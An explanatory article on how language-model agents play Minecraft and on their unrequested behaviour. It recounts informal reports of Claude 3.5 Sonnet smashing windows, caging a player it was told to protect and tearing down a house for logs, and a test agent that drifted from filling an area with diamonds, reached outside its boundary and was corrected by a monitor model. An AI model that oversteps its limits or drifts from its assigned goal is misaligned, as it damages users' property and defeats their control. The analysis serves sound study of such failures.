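# Emergent and unspecified behaviour of language-model agents in Minecraft

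## How a language model plays Minecraft, and what counts as unspecified behaviour

A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) running in a loop. It receives a description of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives the result and continues. Since 2023 researchers and hobbyists have connected such agents to characters in the video game Minecraft, at first one at a time and later in societies of up to a thousand. The agents often do things that nobody asked for. Observers have described agents that broke windows to enter a house, walled in the player they had orders to protect, appointed a leader or rationed food. Such acts do not necessarily reflect the character of the model, because they can also result from the software that connects it to the game, the instructions it was given, the rules of Minecraft or chance.

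### The game

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated landscape of cubic blocks, each a metre across. Players mainly add and destroy blocks, according to *Gameplay*, an article in the game's wiki. Hills, trees and houses are all made of blocks, and a player can dig out nearly any block, carry it off and place it elsewhere. The basic rules treat a hillside and somebody's wall the same way. Players craft tools, food and furniture from raw materials by following fixed recipes. For example, one oak log yields four planks, planks yield sticks, and planks and sticks together yield a wooden pickaxe, which the player can use to mine stone for a better one.

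According to the wiki's article *Game mode*, players in survival mode have to gather all their materials themselves and watch their health and hunger bars. Monsters appear in the dark, so the first night is dangerous without a shelter. Torches keep monsters from appearing nearby, and sleeping in a bed skips the night. A character whose hunger bar runs low can no longer sprint or heal. Once the bar is empty, according to Gamepedia, starvation reduces the character's health from 20 points to 10 on Easy difficulty, 1 on Normal and 0 on Hard. An agent that hoards bread may therefore be doing so to survive if it is playing on Hard, but hunger alone cannot kill it on Easy.

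Death is usually only a setback. The character drops what it was carrying and returns to its bed or its starting point. The dropped items vanish after a few minutes, so players hurry back for them.

Players on the same server talk by typing into a shared chat. Those with the right permissions can also type server commands, which begin with a slash and bypass the ordinary rules. For example, /gamemode switches a player out of survival mode, and /fill instantly fills a box-shaped region with one kind of block, a job that could take hours by hand.

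Minecraft has an optional ending, a fight with a boss called the Ender Dragon. O'Reilly's *Dig a Giant Hole*, a chapter from a beginner's guide to modifying the game, notes that many players enjoy Minecraft without ever attempting this fight. People build cathedrals, keep bees or dig holes. An agent that enters the game without a task therefore has to find something to do, just as a human player does.

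### One turn of the loop

PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* is an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program control a Minecraft character and read the world as data. The character joins a server as any player's would, but the program only exchanges network messages with the server. It never runs the game client, so no picture of the world is drawn. The rival tool M1 does control the real client, and its developers point out that a Mineflayer bot cannot detect anything that only the client would draw.

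Mineflayer can make a character walk, dig, place blocks, craft and attack, but it doesn't decide what to do or in what order. The language model makes those decisions, and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools, scripted reflexes and a route planner connects the two. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the "harness" and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Changing either one may change what the character does, and an onlooker in the game sees only their combined effect.

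A turn begins when the scaffold describes the situation in text. In a setup that connects Minecraft to Lemonade Server, software for running language models on a home computer, one such description lists the character's coordinates, full health, full hunger bar, the plains around it, clear weather, grass underfoot, the time (afternoon), its current action (none) and the name of one human player nearby. The scaffold adds the standing instructions, the recent conversation and any saved notes, and sends everything to the model. This step, the model call, is the only one in the turn where the language model decides anything.

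The model answers with text. In some scaffolds the answer is a short ready-made command; in others it is a program. A small program for fetching wood with Mineflayer could look like this:

```js
const { goals } = require('mineflayer-pathfinder');

const log = bot.findBlock({
  matching: bot.registry.blocksByName.oak_log.id,
  maxDistance: 32
});
if (!log) return 'No oak log within 32 blocks.';

const { x, y, z } = log.position;
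await bot.pathfinder.goto(new goals.GoalNear(x, y, z, 2));
await bot.dig(log);
return `Dug one oak log. Health ${bot.health}, food ${bot.food}.`;
```

The scaffold runs these lines inside a function that supplies `bot`, the character. The program searches for the nearest oak log within 32 blocks and stops with a message if there is none. Otherwise the route planner walks the character to within two blocks of the log, and the character digs it out. The model chose the log as the target but left the path to the planner. If the planner's settings allow digging, the character may dig through a hedge or a wall on the way without the model having decided that it should.

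The last line sends a sentence back to the scaffold, which puts it into the next prompt. The agent gets no other information about the outcome. The word "dug" is deliberate because a broken log drops to the ground as an item, which the character still has to walk over to pick up. If the model had written "collected" without checking the inventory, its next decision would be based on having a log it might not have.

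The last part of a turn is memory. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold must resend the history each time. When the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. The agent loses anything the summary omits, unless it also saved that information elsewhere.

The game keeps running while the model reads, thinks and writes its next program, and a character can drown in that time. In the day-long run that Faldor, Singh and Raileanu describe in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), each character had a program running about 40 per cent of the time, and those three steps took up the rest.

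Older research mostly used agents that play from pixels. They receive the picture a human would see and respond with key presses and mouse movements, such as "jump" or "look up". These agents needed long, specialised training on recorded play or by trial and error. A Mineflayer agent doesn't have to learn to see or move, and it can perceive some things a person can't. Faldor and colleagues report that the library reveals blocks behind solid rock, for example. But where a person would see a cottage, the agent may have only a list of block names that includes glass panes. When such an agent breaks a window, an observer has to check whether anything in its prompt indicated that there was a house.

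### What Mindcraft adds

Mindcraft is an open-source scaffold built on Mineflayer that lets chat models play Minecraft. White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Collaborating Action by Action* and use it for experiments, though its developers had previously aimed it at casual play. Its main addition is a set of 47 commands that the model can write into its reply. To hand over some wood with Mineflayer alone, a model must write code that finds the other player, walks there, looks up the logs in the inventory and drops them. With Mindcraft, it writes `!givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4)`. The agent must also use commands, such as `!nearbyBlocks` or `!entities`, to get most information about its surroundings.

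For anything outside the list, `!newAction` has a model write a Mineflayer program. This option is off by default, and Mindcraft's developers warn in the README that it lets a language model run code on the user's computer. Users can also assign different models to conversation and coding, so in some setups one model decides to build a wall and another determines what it looks like.

One of the logs that White and colleagues print shows the loop. An agent named Jill is making mushroom stew with a partner, and her summarised memory lists a brown mushroom among her possessions. She issues the crafting command and gets back a message that she lacks the ingredients, which are a brown mushroom, a red mushroom and a bowl. She then searches within 64 blocks, finds a brown mushroom, collects it, repeats the command and makes the stew. Someone watching in the game would have seen her leave to find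 a mushroom when she apparently had all the ingredients. Either the summary was wrong or the mushroom had gone missing since it was written.

In the same paper, White and colleagues measured how much such machinery contributes. They ran an ablation, a repeat of an experiment with one component removed, on crafting tasks, using the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, throughout. With the full scaffold, the agents succeeded in 36 per cent of tasks. Removing either the memory summaries or the sample exchanges in the prompt reduced this to 12 per cent. The number of tasks is small. If the ablation used the same 25 crafting tasks as the paper's main comparison, successes fell from nine to three.

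Mindcraft also has scripted reflexes called modes. The paper's list of commands describes a mode as an automatic behaviour that constantly checks the environment and responds to it, so a mode acts between model calls. The paper does not list the modes by name, but a sample configuration from Lemonade Server has self_preservation, unstuck, self_defense, hunting, item_collecting and torch_placing switched on and cowardice switched off. In the prompt with the grassy plain, cowardice is on. Two users running the same model in the same world could therefore see different responses to a zombie, with the agent fleeing only for the user who has cowardice on.

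Judging by the modes' names, many of a character's apparent decisions may come from this layer. A character that kills a passing sheep, picks up a dead companion's sword or lights the village at dusk may be running the `hunting`, `item_collecting` or `torch_placing` mode. The model has some control, since it can turn modes on or off with `!setMode` and pause all of them with `!stay`, but leaving a default unchanged is a weak kind of choice.

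Even people who work on Mindcraft can disagree about which actions are reflexes. atiweb (2026), a contributor who proposed several new reflexes, wrote that self_preservation covers drowning, burning, lava and damage at low health, but that eating required a command from the model, which often failed to give it. Another contributor had thought that agents already ate automatically. atiweb had searched only two files for words like "food" and "hunger", so the search could have missed an add-on loaded by another file. Finding out whether a particular agent eats automatically or on the model's command requires checking the version that was running.

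### Unspecified behaviour and its two kinds

Unspecified behaviour is anything an agent does that its instructions neither asked for nor described. The instructions include all the text that the scaffold gives the model, which is often far more than the user typed. In the experiments of White and colleagues, the agents' opening message tells them to start a conversation and share resources, and a sample exchange shows two bots agreeing that one will build the base of a house and the other the walls. Cooperation under that prompt is therefore specified behaviour, even if it looks spontaneous in the game. The command for attacking another player comes with the note "Remember this is just a game and does not cause real life harm", which gives an agent some encouragement to attack.

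Two kinds of unspecified behaviour call for different explanations. A *chosen means* is a method the agent finds for reaching a goal it was given. An *unprompted goal* is one the agent takes up without being instructed to. Four invented cases show how to tell them apart.

- A player tells an agent to reach a village on the far side of a ravine. It builds a bridge. Nobody mentioned a bridge, so this is a chosen means, and a welcome one. Most unspecified behaviour is of this dull sort, and an agent without any would be useless.
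- A player asks for sixteen oak planks, and the agent takes them out of the floor of the player's house. This too is a chosen means. The hole is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and the user did not want.
- An agent with orders to mine iron delivers the iron, then spends the next day laying out a flower garden around the mine entrance. The garden does nothing for the iron. It is an unprompted goal.
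- An agent with orders to supply a village with wheat plants a field, fences it, and then drives off every player who comes near, including those who only want to cross. The field and the fence are chosen means. The driving-off is borderline. It may protect the harvest, in which case it is a crude means to the assigned end, or the agent may have begun to treat the field as its own.

Changing the conditions might settle the wheat farmer case, but describing it in more detail would not. If the agent lets people through once the village has all the wheat it needs, the hostility looks like a means of securing the wheat. If it still chases them from an empty field, the hostility is more likely to be a separate goal, though an instruction left in the prompt could have the same effect. The agent's own explanation in chat is worth recording but proves little, because the model may be making up a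 reason after the fact.

Some unspecified acts fit neither kind. A reflex may place a torch, or the route planner may break a hedge, without the model aiming to do either. Scaffolds can also prolong an aim. When Mindcraft's `!goal` command sets a goal, the scaffold keeps prompting the agent to work towards it indefinitely. If a model sets itself the goal of building a lighthouse this way, the idea comes from the model, but much of the persistence comes from the software.

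### Three uses of "emergent"

Writers on these agents often use the word "emergent", in at least three ways. Sometimes it means that the behaviour surprised the observer. This depends on the observer as much as on the agent, because someone who has read the list of Mindcraft's modes will be surprised less often.

"Emergent" sometimes means that the behaviour was not in the instructions, and "unspecified" is the plainer word for this. Faldor and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense when they call specialised roles, shared notes and rescued items emergent, because the instructions did not mention roles, chests or rescues. They add that the instructions did ask for notes in a shared memory, so for the notes the claim covers only what the agents wrote and how they used it.

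In the third, narrow sense, emergent behaviour is a pattern, usually of a group, that arises from many separate decisions and that no instruction or program describes. Suppose ten agents each have orders to put spare goods into the nearest chest with room in it, and after a week nearly everything is in one depot by the river, though no agent planned a depot. The pattern is emergent even if an attentive programmer could have predicted it. The behaviour of the agent that tore up the floor for planks is not emergent in this sense, even though it surprised its owner. White and colleagues use this third sense when they remark that large groups of agents show signs of forming societies or cultures, but they offer this as a subject for future study and report no measurements.

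### Why researchers use Minecraft

Minecraft gives an agent more room to do things nobody asked for than a multiple-choice test does. The game has no fixed goal, there are many ways to achieve most goals, and a run can last for hours or days, long enough for the effects of small habits to accumulate. Agents can work alone, in teams or against each other. As early as 2023, Voyager, a system that wrote its own Mineflayer programs, explored the game without a fixed task.

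Because everything passes through text, researchers can also keep a complete record. Faldor and colleagues stored every program with its output, every chat message and the server's log of deaths, and they saved a copy of the game world every five minutes. Researchers can use such records to check whether a command, a program or neither preceded a given act, which they can't learn from a video of the game. Informal reports seldom include these records.

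Failure also does little harm inside the game, because characters respawn and an operator can restore a ruined village from a saved copy. Outside the game, safety depends on the scaffold. Mindcraft's developers advise running the software in a sealed-off container if the bot is allowed to write code, and tell users never to connect such a bot to a public server.

The main drawback is that the models were trained on a lot of text about Minecraft. Guides, forum threads, recipes and Mineflayer code were all on the web when developers collected training data. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this for their own model and say that their run tests whether an agent can turn that knowledge into working programs and teamwork, not whether it can play an unfamiliar game. White and colleagues found that models did better at cooking than at crafting, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 0.64 against 0.47, and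 suggest that training data helps more with cooking. They did not test that explanation, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways.

The Minecraft texts a model was trained on also make its unspecified behaviour hard to interpret, because they are full of players who wall off villages, found towns, hold mock elections, hoard diamonds and play tricks on their friends. When an agent does one of these things unasked, it may have worked out that the situation called for it, or it may be continuing a kind of story that is common in its training data. The log of the run will often look the same in both cases.

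## Informal reports: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on a shared server

In October 2024 janus, a pseudonymous researcher who posts on X as @repligate, described a Minecraft server to which a group of players had added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus using Mindcraft. Opus mostly chatted, while Sonnet pursued whatever the players asked for so relentlessly that janus called it "terrifying".

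Micael copied the text of the post to a discussion forum in *AI trying to play Minecraft*. The copy contains no prompts, programs or chat logs, and janus doesn't say which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was playing, although Anthropic released an upgraded one that same month. The account rests on one player's recollection, and even the lines attributed to Sonnet look like paraphrases, because janus introduces them with phrases such as "it would be like".

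### Opus in the chat, Sonnet in the mine

According to janus, Opus was "a harmless goofball" that often forgot to do anything in the game because it got carried away role-playing in the chat. janus mentions no particular instruction to Opus, so the behaviour is hard to classify. If the players had given it a job, the role-play was an unprompted goal that displaced the job, but if they were only talking to it, Opus was doing what chat models normally do. Mindcraft also makes such idleness easy, because a character does nothing when its model replies only in prose.

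Sonnet behaved very differently. When the players said something like "Sonnet we need some gold", it announced that it was now focusing on maximising gold acquisition. It wrote self-critical notes in a diary and changed its strategy when something didn't work. The players rarely saw it gathering resources, but they saw the holes it had drilled into the landscape, and janus often fell into them. As janus interprets it, Sonnet "had no chill" and focused entirely on a goal as soon as it had one.

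The open holes were a side effect of the decision to mine for gold ore, which lies underground and has to be dug out. A considerate player might have covered the shafts afterwards, but this takes time and nobody had asked for it.

The step from "some gold" to maximising gold would be more interesting, if it happened, because it would turn a request that a few ingots could satisfy into one with no limit. But both sides of the exchange are paraphrased, so "maximize" could be janus's word rather than Sonnet's. Sonnet's persistence may also have come partly from Mindcraft's `!goal` command, which prompts the agent repeatedly. A log would show whether Sonnet had used it.

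The two models were on the same server and presumably shared a scaffold and a world, so comparing them provides a rough control. Software alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Opus chatted while Sonnet mined. The comparison is much less useful for understanding the damage, because Opus seldom did anything in the game and had few chances to dig a hole or break a window.

### The broken windows

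The players had a house with a chest in it, and Sonnet sometimes brought things back there. According to janus, it smashed the windows every time it went in or out, and never used the door or made a hole in the walls. Nobody had told it how to enter. janus wrote, "Perhaps this was the least-action path."

Sonnet chose to supply the players by delivering goods to the chest, and the broken glass was a side effect. Collecting glass can't have been the goal, because a broken glass block leaves nothing behind unless the player's tool has a special enchantment. It is unclear whether the language model or the route planner picked the window.

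Mineflayer characters commonly navigate with the plugin *Mineflayer-pathfinder*. It uses A*, a standard search method that scores each step along possible paths and looks for the path with the lowest total. Four of the plugin's settings are relevant here.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `canDig` | true | The character may break blocks that are in its way |
| `digCost` | 1 | Breaking a block adds to the cost of a path |
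| `canOpenDoors` | false | The character doesn't open gates; the documentation calls the feature "unreliable and known to be buggy" |
| `blocksCantBreak` | chests and all unbreakable blocks | The character never digs through these |

A later copy of the documentation from PrismarineJS has the same defaults for digging. The description of `canOpenDoors` mentions only fence gates, despite its name, so the plugin may not have been able to open house doors at all.

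Under these defaults, the planner treats a closed door as an obstacle like any other. If Sonnet issued a command to go to the chest and the house was in the way, the planner would choose the easiest path and have the character break through part of the house. It would do the same on the way out. This could happen without Sonnet knowing that the house was there or choosing to avoid the door.

The preference for windows over walls is harder to explain. It would make sense if the path planner adds a flat penalty for each broken block and also counts the time that digging takes. Glass breaks in a fraction of the time that planks or stone need, so a window would be worth a detour. The flat penalty alone would not produce this preference. A character is two blocks tall, so it usually has to clear two blocks wherever it breaks in, and the penalty would be the same for a wall and a tall window. The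 planner would then choose the nearest piece of wall over a window three steps out of the way, and over many visits the players should have found some holes in the walls.

The default settings are enough to explain why Sonnet ignored the door. They explain the preference for glass only if the planner assigns higher costs to blocks that take longer to dig, or if the windows were on the most direct route. The documentation describes `digCost` only as an additional cost for breaking blocks and gives no formula for different materials. Mindcraft could also have overridden the defaults.

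The observation has a weakness. The players could tell that Sonnet had visited, janus writes, because the windows were broken, so they could have missed a visit through the door unless they were also checking the chest. Somebody must also have kept replacing the glass, or the house must have had a lot of windows, because Sonnet could otherwise have entered through a window that was already broken.

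A simple experiment could test whether the model or the planner was responsible for breaking the windows. An experimenter could send a scripted character, with no language model, from the mine to the chest under the same settings. If it broke the windows too, Sonnet may have decided only to go to the chest. The experimenter could then forbid the planner to dig through the house by using the plugin's `exclusionAreasBreak`, a list of functions that add a penalty for breaking particular blocks. A penalty of 100 rules the move out. If Sonnet then wrote its own code to break the glass, the choice would clearly be the model's.

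### Sonnet as a bodyguard

At some point the players asked Sonnet to protect them. It began teleporting from one player to the next every few seconds, scanning around each one and killing anything that threatened them. janus found this disconcerting but very effective, since monsters died within seconds of appearing. The killing hardly counts as unspecified behaviour, because fighting off monsters is much of what protection means in Minecraft, but Sonnet chose to do it by patrolling.

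Players in survival mode can't normally teleport, so someone must have given Sonnet's character permission to use server commands. Without that permission, Sonnet would have had to walk between the players it was guarding, and its patrol would have seemed much less unnerving and probably less competent.

Mindcraft's scripted reflexes may have killed some of the monsters. If the `self_defense` mode was on, Sonnet may only have had to arrive next to a player for the reflex to start fighting. The reflex wouldn't explain the jumps between players, which came every few seconds. That timing suggests a program running in a loop, so Sonnet may have made one decision that looked to the players like dozens. Repeating the episode with all modes switched off would show how much of the fighting Sonnet did itself.

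Then someone told Sonnet to protect janus specifically. Sonnet wrote a subroutine that teleported to janus and scanned for threats as before, but also built a barrier of blocks around janus. At first janus thought this was an attack and tried to run away, but the subroutine followed and kept building. In janus's view, Sonnet's "efforts at protection went too far".

Sonnet also chose the barrier to keep zombies out, which a wall does, and trapping janus was a side effect. Nothing in the account suggests that Sonnet had developed a separate goal of imprisoning anyone.

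Of all the episodes on the server, this is probably the one where the behaviour came most from the model rather than the software around it. The route planner can place blocks, but only to help its own character get somewhere, and a built-in reflex for walling in other players would be odd to include. Writing the subroutine required Mindcraft's code-writing option, which a user turns on by setting `allow_insecure_coding` to true, according to Mindcraft's *Documentation*. This matches janus's remark that the group eventually gave Sonnet "unsafe code execution" permissions. janus doesn't say which of the other episodes came before that change.

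The pursuit sounds like the most sinister part of the story, but it takes very little code. An invented program for the same job might look like this, with made-up helper functions for the fighting and building:

```js
while (protecting) {
  bot.chat('/tp janus');               // jump to the player
  await attackNearbyMonsters();
  const p = bot.players['janus'].entity.position.floored();
  for (const gap of gapsAround(p)) {
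    await placeBlock(gap);             // fill the spaces next to the player
  }
}
```

Each pass through the loop looks up janus's current position, so the wall automatically follows a fleeing player. The program never checks why the player is running. If Sonnet's subroutine worked this way, Sonnet's mistake was leaving out that check when it wrote the code, and it may not have reconsidered while the code was running.

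janus also noticed that Sonnet replied to the output of its programs as though to a living being, with remarks like "Thanks for the stats". It had done the same, janus adds, in an earlier incident in which it left the researcher Buck Shlegeris's computer unusable. janus concluded that it did not seem to distinguish between the animate and inanimate parts of its environment. There is a duller explanation. A chat model receives program output and players' messages as text in the same conversation, and its training has taught it to answer politely. Thanking a program is thus weak evidence about how Sonnet regarded people.

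### The comparison with Bostrom

janus called Sonnet's behaviour "the closest thing I've seen to Bostrom-style catastrophic AI misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal, including a trivial one. Whatever the goal is, a capable machine has reasons to gather resources, keep itself running and prevent people from changing its goal. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible might therefore consume everything within reach, people included, without any malice towards them. Bostrom also described machines that fulfil a goal in a way its authors would hate. Asked to make people smile, such a machine might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

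The barrier around janus resembles the grins in Bostrom's example. A walled-in player is safe from zombies, and the instruction didn't specify that the player should be able to leave. Sonnet's digging also fits the comparison, because Sonnet got the gold but other people fell into the shafts. janus thought Sonnet was "innocently and single-mindedly" committed to its objectives, which is consistent with Bostrom's argument because that argument doesn't require malice.

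Evidence from outside the game suggests that later Claude models do tend to pursue tasks this narrowly. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found "recklessness", which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. These were newer models in a different setting, so the findings make janus's interpretation more plausible but don't show what caused the events on the server.

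Sonnet's reported behaviour lacks what makes Bostrom's machine catastrophic, which is that it accumulates power for its own purposes and resists correction. Sonnet gathered gold because the players had asked for it, and took up guard duty when they asked for that. janus does not describe it ignoring an order to stop. Sonnet also differed from Bostrom's single agent with a single aim because it was a language model combined with a route planner, reflexes and server permissions, some of which could have made it look more single-minded than the model was.

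janus may also have been inclined to see the two models in a certain light. In a post on the forum LessWrong, janus answers a question that begins "you say opus 3 is close to aligned". Someone who already admired Opus could easily remember its failure to do anything as charming. A player who needed wood might have found the same behaviour useless, and might have preferred Sonnet.

### Other reports, and what anecdotes can establish

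A second report from the same month gives a clearer cause. In *AI #87*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi writes that Claude Sonnet tore down somebody's house for wood while trying to build a treehouse on a Minecraft server. It had used the command `collectBlocks("jungle_logs",15)`, which doesn't distinguish logs in a wall from logs in a tree. Sonnet continued until the owner noticed and told it to stop.

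Sonnet chose to collect logs as a means to its goal, and ruined the house as a side effect. It chose the command, which then determined which blocks were removed. A human player would have had to walk up to the house and look at it before taking it apart, but Sonnet could request fifteen logs without ever learning where they came from. Its ability to change the world therefore exceeded its ability to perceive it. It could still have checked the surroundings first, as a more careful agent might have done.

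The philosopher Seth Lazar responded that, where it matters, such agents need verifiers or the ability to recognise the morally relevant features of a new situation. Zvi agreed that this seems necessary but thought it raised further questions. In this case, a verifier would first have to work out that a group of logs was a house and that it belonged to someone, because a log's block name includes neither fact.

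Other hobbyists saw nothing alarming. Adonis Singh used Mindcraft to connect the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the game and told it to build a massive mansion step by step. Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion with domes* describes arches, lighting, contrasting colours and a detailed interior. Singh had asked for the mansion, so only its design was unspecified. The worst side effect he mentioned was that his computer nearly crashed. However, the article is about the architecture, so it probably would not have mentioned any damage to nearby trees.

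The hobby project Claude's Minecraft Adventures streams a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, playing the game live. The project runs a Minecraft client and gives Claude tools to see and control it. The project's movement software may handle doors differently from the software on janus's server, so even if Opus 4.5 always used the door, that wouldn't show that newer models are more considerate.

If janus's account is accurate, it shows that a 2024 model with permission to write code could respond to a request for protection by building a moving cage. One anecdote can't establish how often this happens, because people are more likely to post about an AI walling someone in than about an uneventful session of fetching wood.

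Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires counting the uneventful runs as well. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes an example from Anthropic, which searched 414 transcripts of automated tests for surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. An automated classifier found 42 cases for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 36 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 58 for Claude Opus 4. The quoted passage doesn't make clear whether the 414 transcripts cover all the models together or each one separately, so the counts can't safely be converted into rates. The tests also weren't about Minecraft, but they provide a comparison that janus's post can't, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not stand out.

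It is even harder to infer causes from a story like janus's, because the players changed several things over time, including the task, the permissions and the person Sonnet was guarding. To find a cause, someone would have to repeat the same situation and change one part at a time. Andrzejewski came closer to this in *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations* by using Minecraft to provoke a failure in an agent system and then fix it.

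## A constructed test: an agent told to fill an area with diamonds

For Apart Research's Agent Security Hackathon, Andrzejewski built Diamond Maximizer, a Minecraft agent told to fill a marked-out area with diamonds and leave the rest of the world alone. After about a dozen actions it began placing other things, and it went on to build a castle out of gold, glass and other valuable blocks. Andrzejewski called this goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal over many actions. Unlike janus's story about Sonnet, his write-up, "Diamonds are Not All You Need", includes the prompt and the coordinates, so readers can check possible explanations against the set-up.

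### The set-up

The area ran from −50 to 50 along both horizontal axes and from −64 to 256 in height. Counting the blocks at both ends of each range, it held 101 × 101 × 321 = 3,274,521 blocks. The agent changed the world by writing server commands, mainly /fill, which can change at most 32,768 blocks at a time. It could fill the area with 107 commands, each covering a horizontal slab three blocks thick. The task was therefore simple but repetitive, and the agent had to keep track of which parts it had filled.

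After each set of commands, the scaffold sent the agent the word "Continue". The goal message stayed at the top of the prompt, followed by only the last ten actions, so by action 14 the agent could no longer see its first few commands. Andrzejewski doesn't mention the agent receiving any report of how much of the area it had filled, and he lists screenshots as a possible improvement.

### Commands that reached outside the boundary

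In early tests, the agent tried many commands besides /fill. It placed single blocks with /setblock, created items and creatures with /give and /summon, and copied existing diamond structures with /clone. It also spawned diamonds on entities (movable things such as players, animals and dropped items). Some of these commands affected places outside the area, and the game crashed.

A boundary made of coordinates only restrains commands that use coordinates. Here are two invented examples:

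```
/fill -50 -64 -50 50 -62 50 minecraft:diamond_block
/execute at @e run setblock ~ ~3 ~ minecraft:diamond_block
```

The first command fills the bottom three layers of the area and changes nothing else. The second puts a diamond block three blocks above every entity in the loaded part of the world, including a cow far outside the boundary, because `@e` selects all of them.

Andrzejewski names `@e` as a source of unintended effects outside the area, and says that at first neither the agent nor the safety system he added later recognised the problem. He doesn't explain the crash, but the agent may have repeatedly dropped diamonds on every entity. Dropped diamonds are entities too, so each round would have created more targets for the next.

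The agent chose to spawn diamonds this way, and the changes outside the area were side effects. Andrzejewski responded by telling the agent to use only /fill, which mostly solved the problem. However, the final prompt he prints still allows any valid Minecraft command, as long as its coordinates are inside the area. He could also have enforced the boundary in the scaffold, so that it held regardless of what the model wrote. A /fill command contains six coordinates, so a short program could have rejected any /fill that reached outside the area, along with every other kind of command that changes the world.

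### From diamond blocks to a castle

With the revised prompt the game stopped crashing, but the agent still didn't finish the job. For the first five to ten actions it made only diamond blocks. At action 14 it started placing diamond ore, and it did so at roughly the same point in several trials. Although the prompt still told it to maximise diamonds, it filled an area with gold ore at action 22. Over the next 20 actions it turned to building its castle, whose materials included end stone, a pale rock from the dimension where the Ender Dragon lives.

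Diamond ore was arguably still a means to the goal, since the prompt asked for as many "diamonds" as possible and diamond ore contains diamonds. It was a poor choice, because a block of ore normally yields one diamond while a player can turn a diamond block into nine. But gold ore contains no diamonds, and a castle of gold and glass takes up space that the agent should have filled with diamonds, so by then it was pursuing an unprompted goal.

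The drift therefore began at either action 14 or action 22, depending on how broadly one reads "diamonds". Evaluators face this problem outside Minecraft too. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testing lacks a general criterion for goal drift, and that distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation is still an open challenge.

### The second model

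To stop the drift, Andrzejewski added a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which periodically checked the agent's actions and restated the goal if the agent had deviated. It had no memory of earlier checks. The agent completed the task in none of the five initial simulations and in all five of the final ones, which included the second model. The prompt had also changed between the two sets, so the second model may not explain all of the improvement. Andrzejewski reports that the method worked with several main models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

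He also writes that the second model completely eliminated goal drift, but elsewhere in the write-up he says that it struggled to recognise subtle drift. The two statements may describe different versions of the system, or both could be true of the final version if "eliminated" refers to the end result. A run succeeded if it left the whole area full of diamond blocks, and a later /fill overwrites what an earlier one placed. The agent could have placed ore at action 14, received a reminder at action 20 and then replaced the ore with diamond blocks. That run would count as a success even though the agent had drifted and the second model had been slow to detect it. He doesn't report how many reminders each run needed, which would help to show which explanation is right.

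Human supervision was not a practical alternative. Players could talk to the agent while it worked, but by the time they spotted a problem, it had moved on to another subtask. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea of a supervising model by training an external agent to steer other agents back towards their goal when they drift.

### Why the agent may have drifted

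Andrzejewski suspects that the drift began with an unusual token. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each with some randomness. After `diamond_`, this agent would usually write `block`, but it might occasionally write `ore`. The ore command then becomes part of the history that the model reads before its next action, which makes ore and similar blocks more likely. Even with the ten-action window, the ore from action 14 was still visible when the agent chose gold ore at action 22, and the gold ore stayed visible for another ten actions.

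There is good evidence that models make more mistakes when their own history contains mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total by looking up a number each turn and adding it. They edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened even with very large models, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. The experiment supports the idea that one deviation leads to more, although a wrong sum is more clearly an error than an unusual block is. It doesn't explain where the first deviation in Minecraft came from.

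The timing is evidence against a purely random start. If the unusual token had a constant one-in-fourteen chance of appearing at each action, it would first appear between actions 12 and 16 in only about one run in seven, yet Andrzejewski saw the change at roughly action 14 in multiple trials. Something more regular probably triggered it. The model may also have been running with so little randomness that the trials were nearly identical, in which case the token wasn't rare at that point.

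The prompt is another possible cause. It described the agent as an all-powerful god, with instructions to use its power "creatively" and to maximise diamonds "in every way possible". An agent that has placed many identical blocks and keeps receiving the message "Continue" could reasonably take that wording as encouragement to try something else. This explains the diamond ore better than the gold, since the instruction was to be creative in making diamonds. But once the agent was looking for variety, a castle was an obvious thing to build in Minecraft.

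The short window could also be responsible. The agent's first commands disappeared from view shortly before the ore appeared, so it may have lost track of what it had filled, decided that the diamonds were finished and started decorating. Newer agents also have trouble completing long jobs that require a set number of items. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 on collecting a requested number of valid items from software repositories. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of nine in each condition when the target was 100. Diamond Maximizer needed about 100 /fill commands.

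However, Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier history made models less likely to repeat their own errors. The short window could therefore have helped start the drift but also slowed its spread.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by making one change at a time and running each version many times.

| Change | If an unusual token is the cause | If the prompt is the cause | If the short window is the cause |
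|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a diamond-ore command at action 5 | Drift starts earlier | Little change | Little change |
| Replace any ore in the visible history with diamond blocks | Drift stops spreading | The agent keeps trying new blocks | The agent still loses its place and deviates |
| Remove the calls for creativity | Drift continues | Drift mostly disappears | Drift continues |
| Lengthen the window to 30 actions | Drift starts at about the same time | Drift starts at about the same time | Drift starts later |

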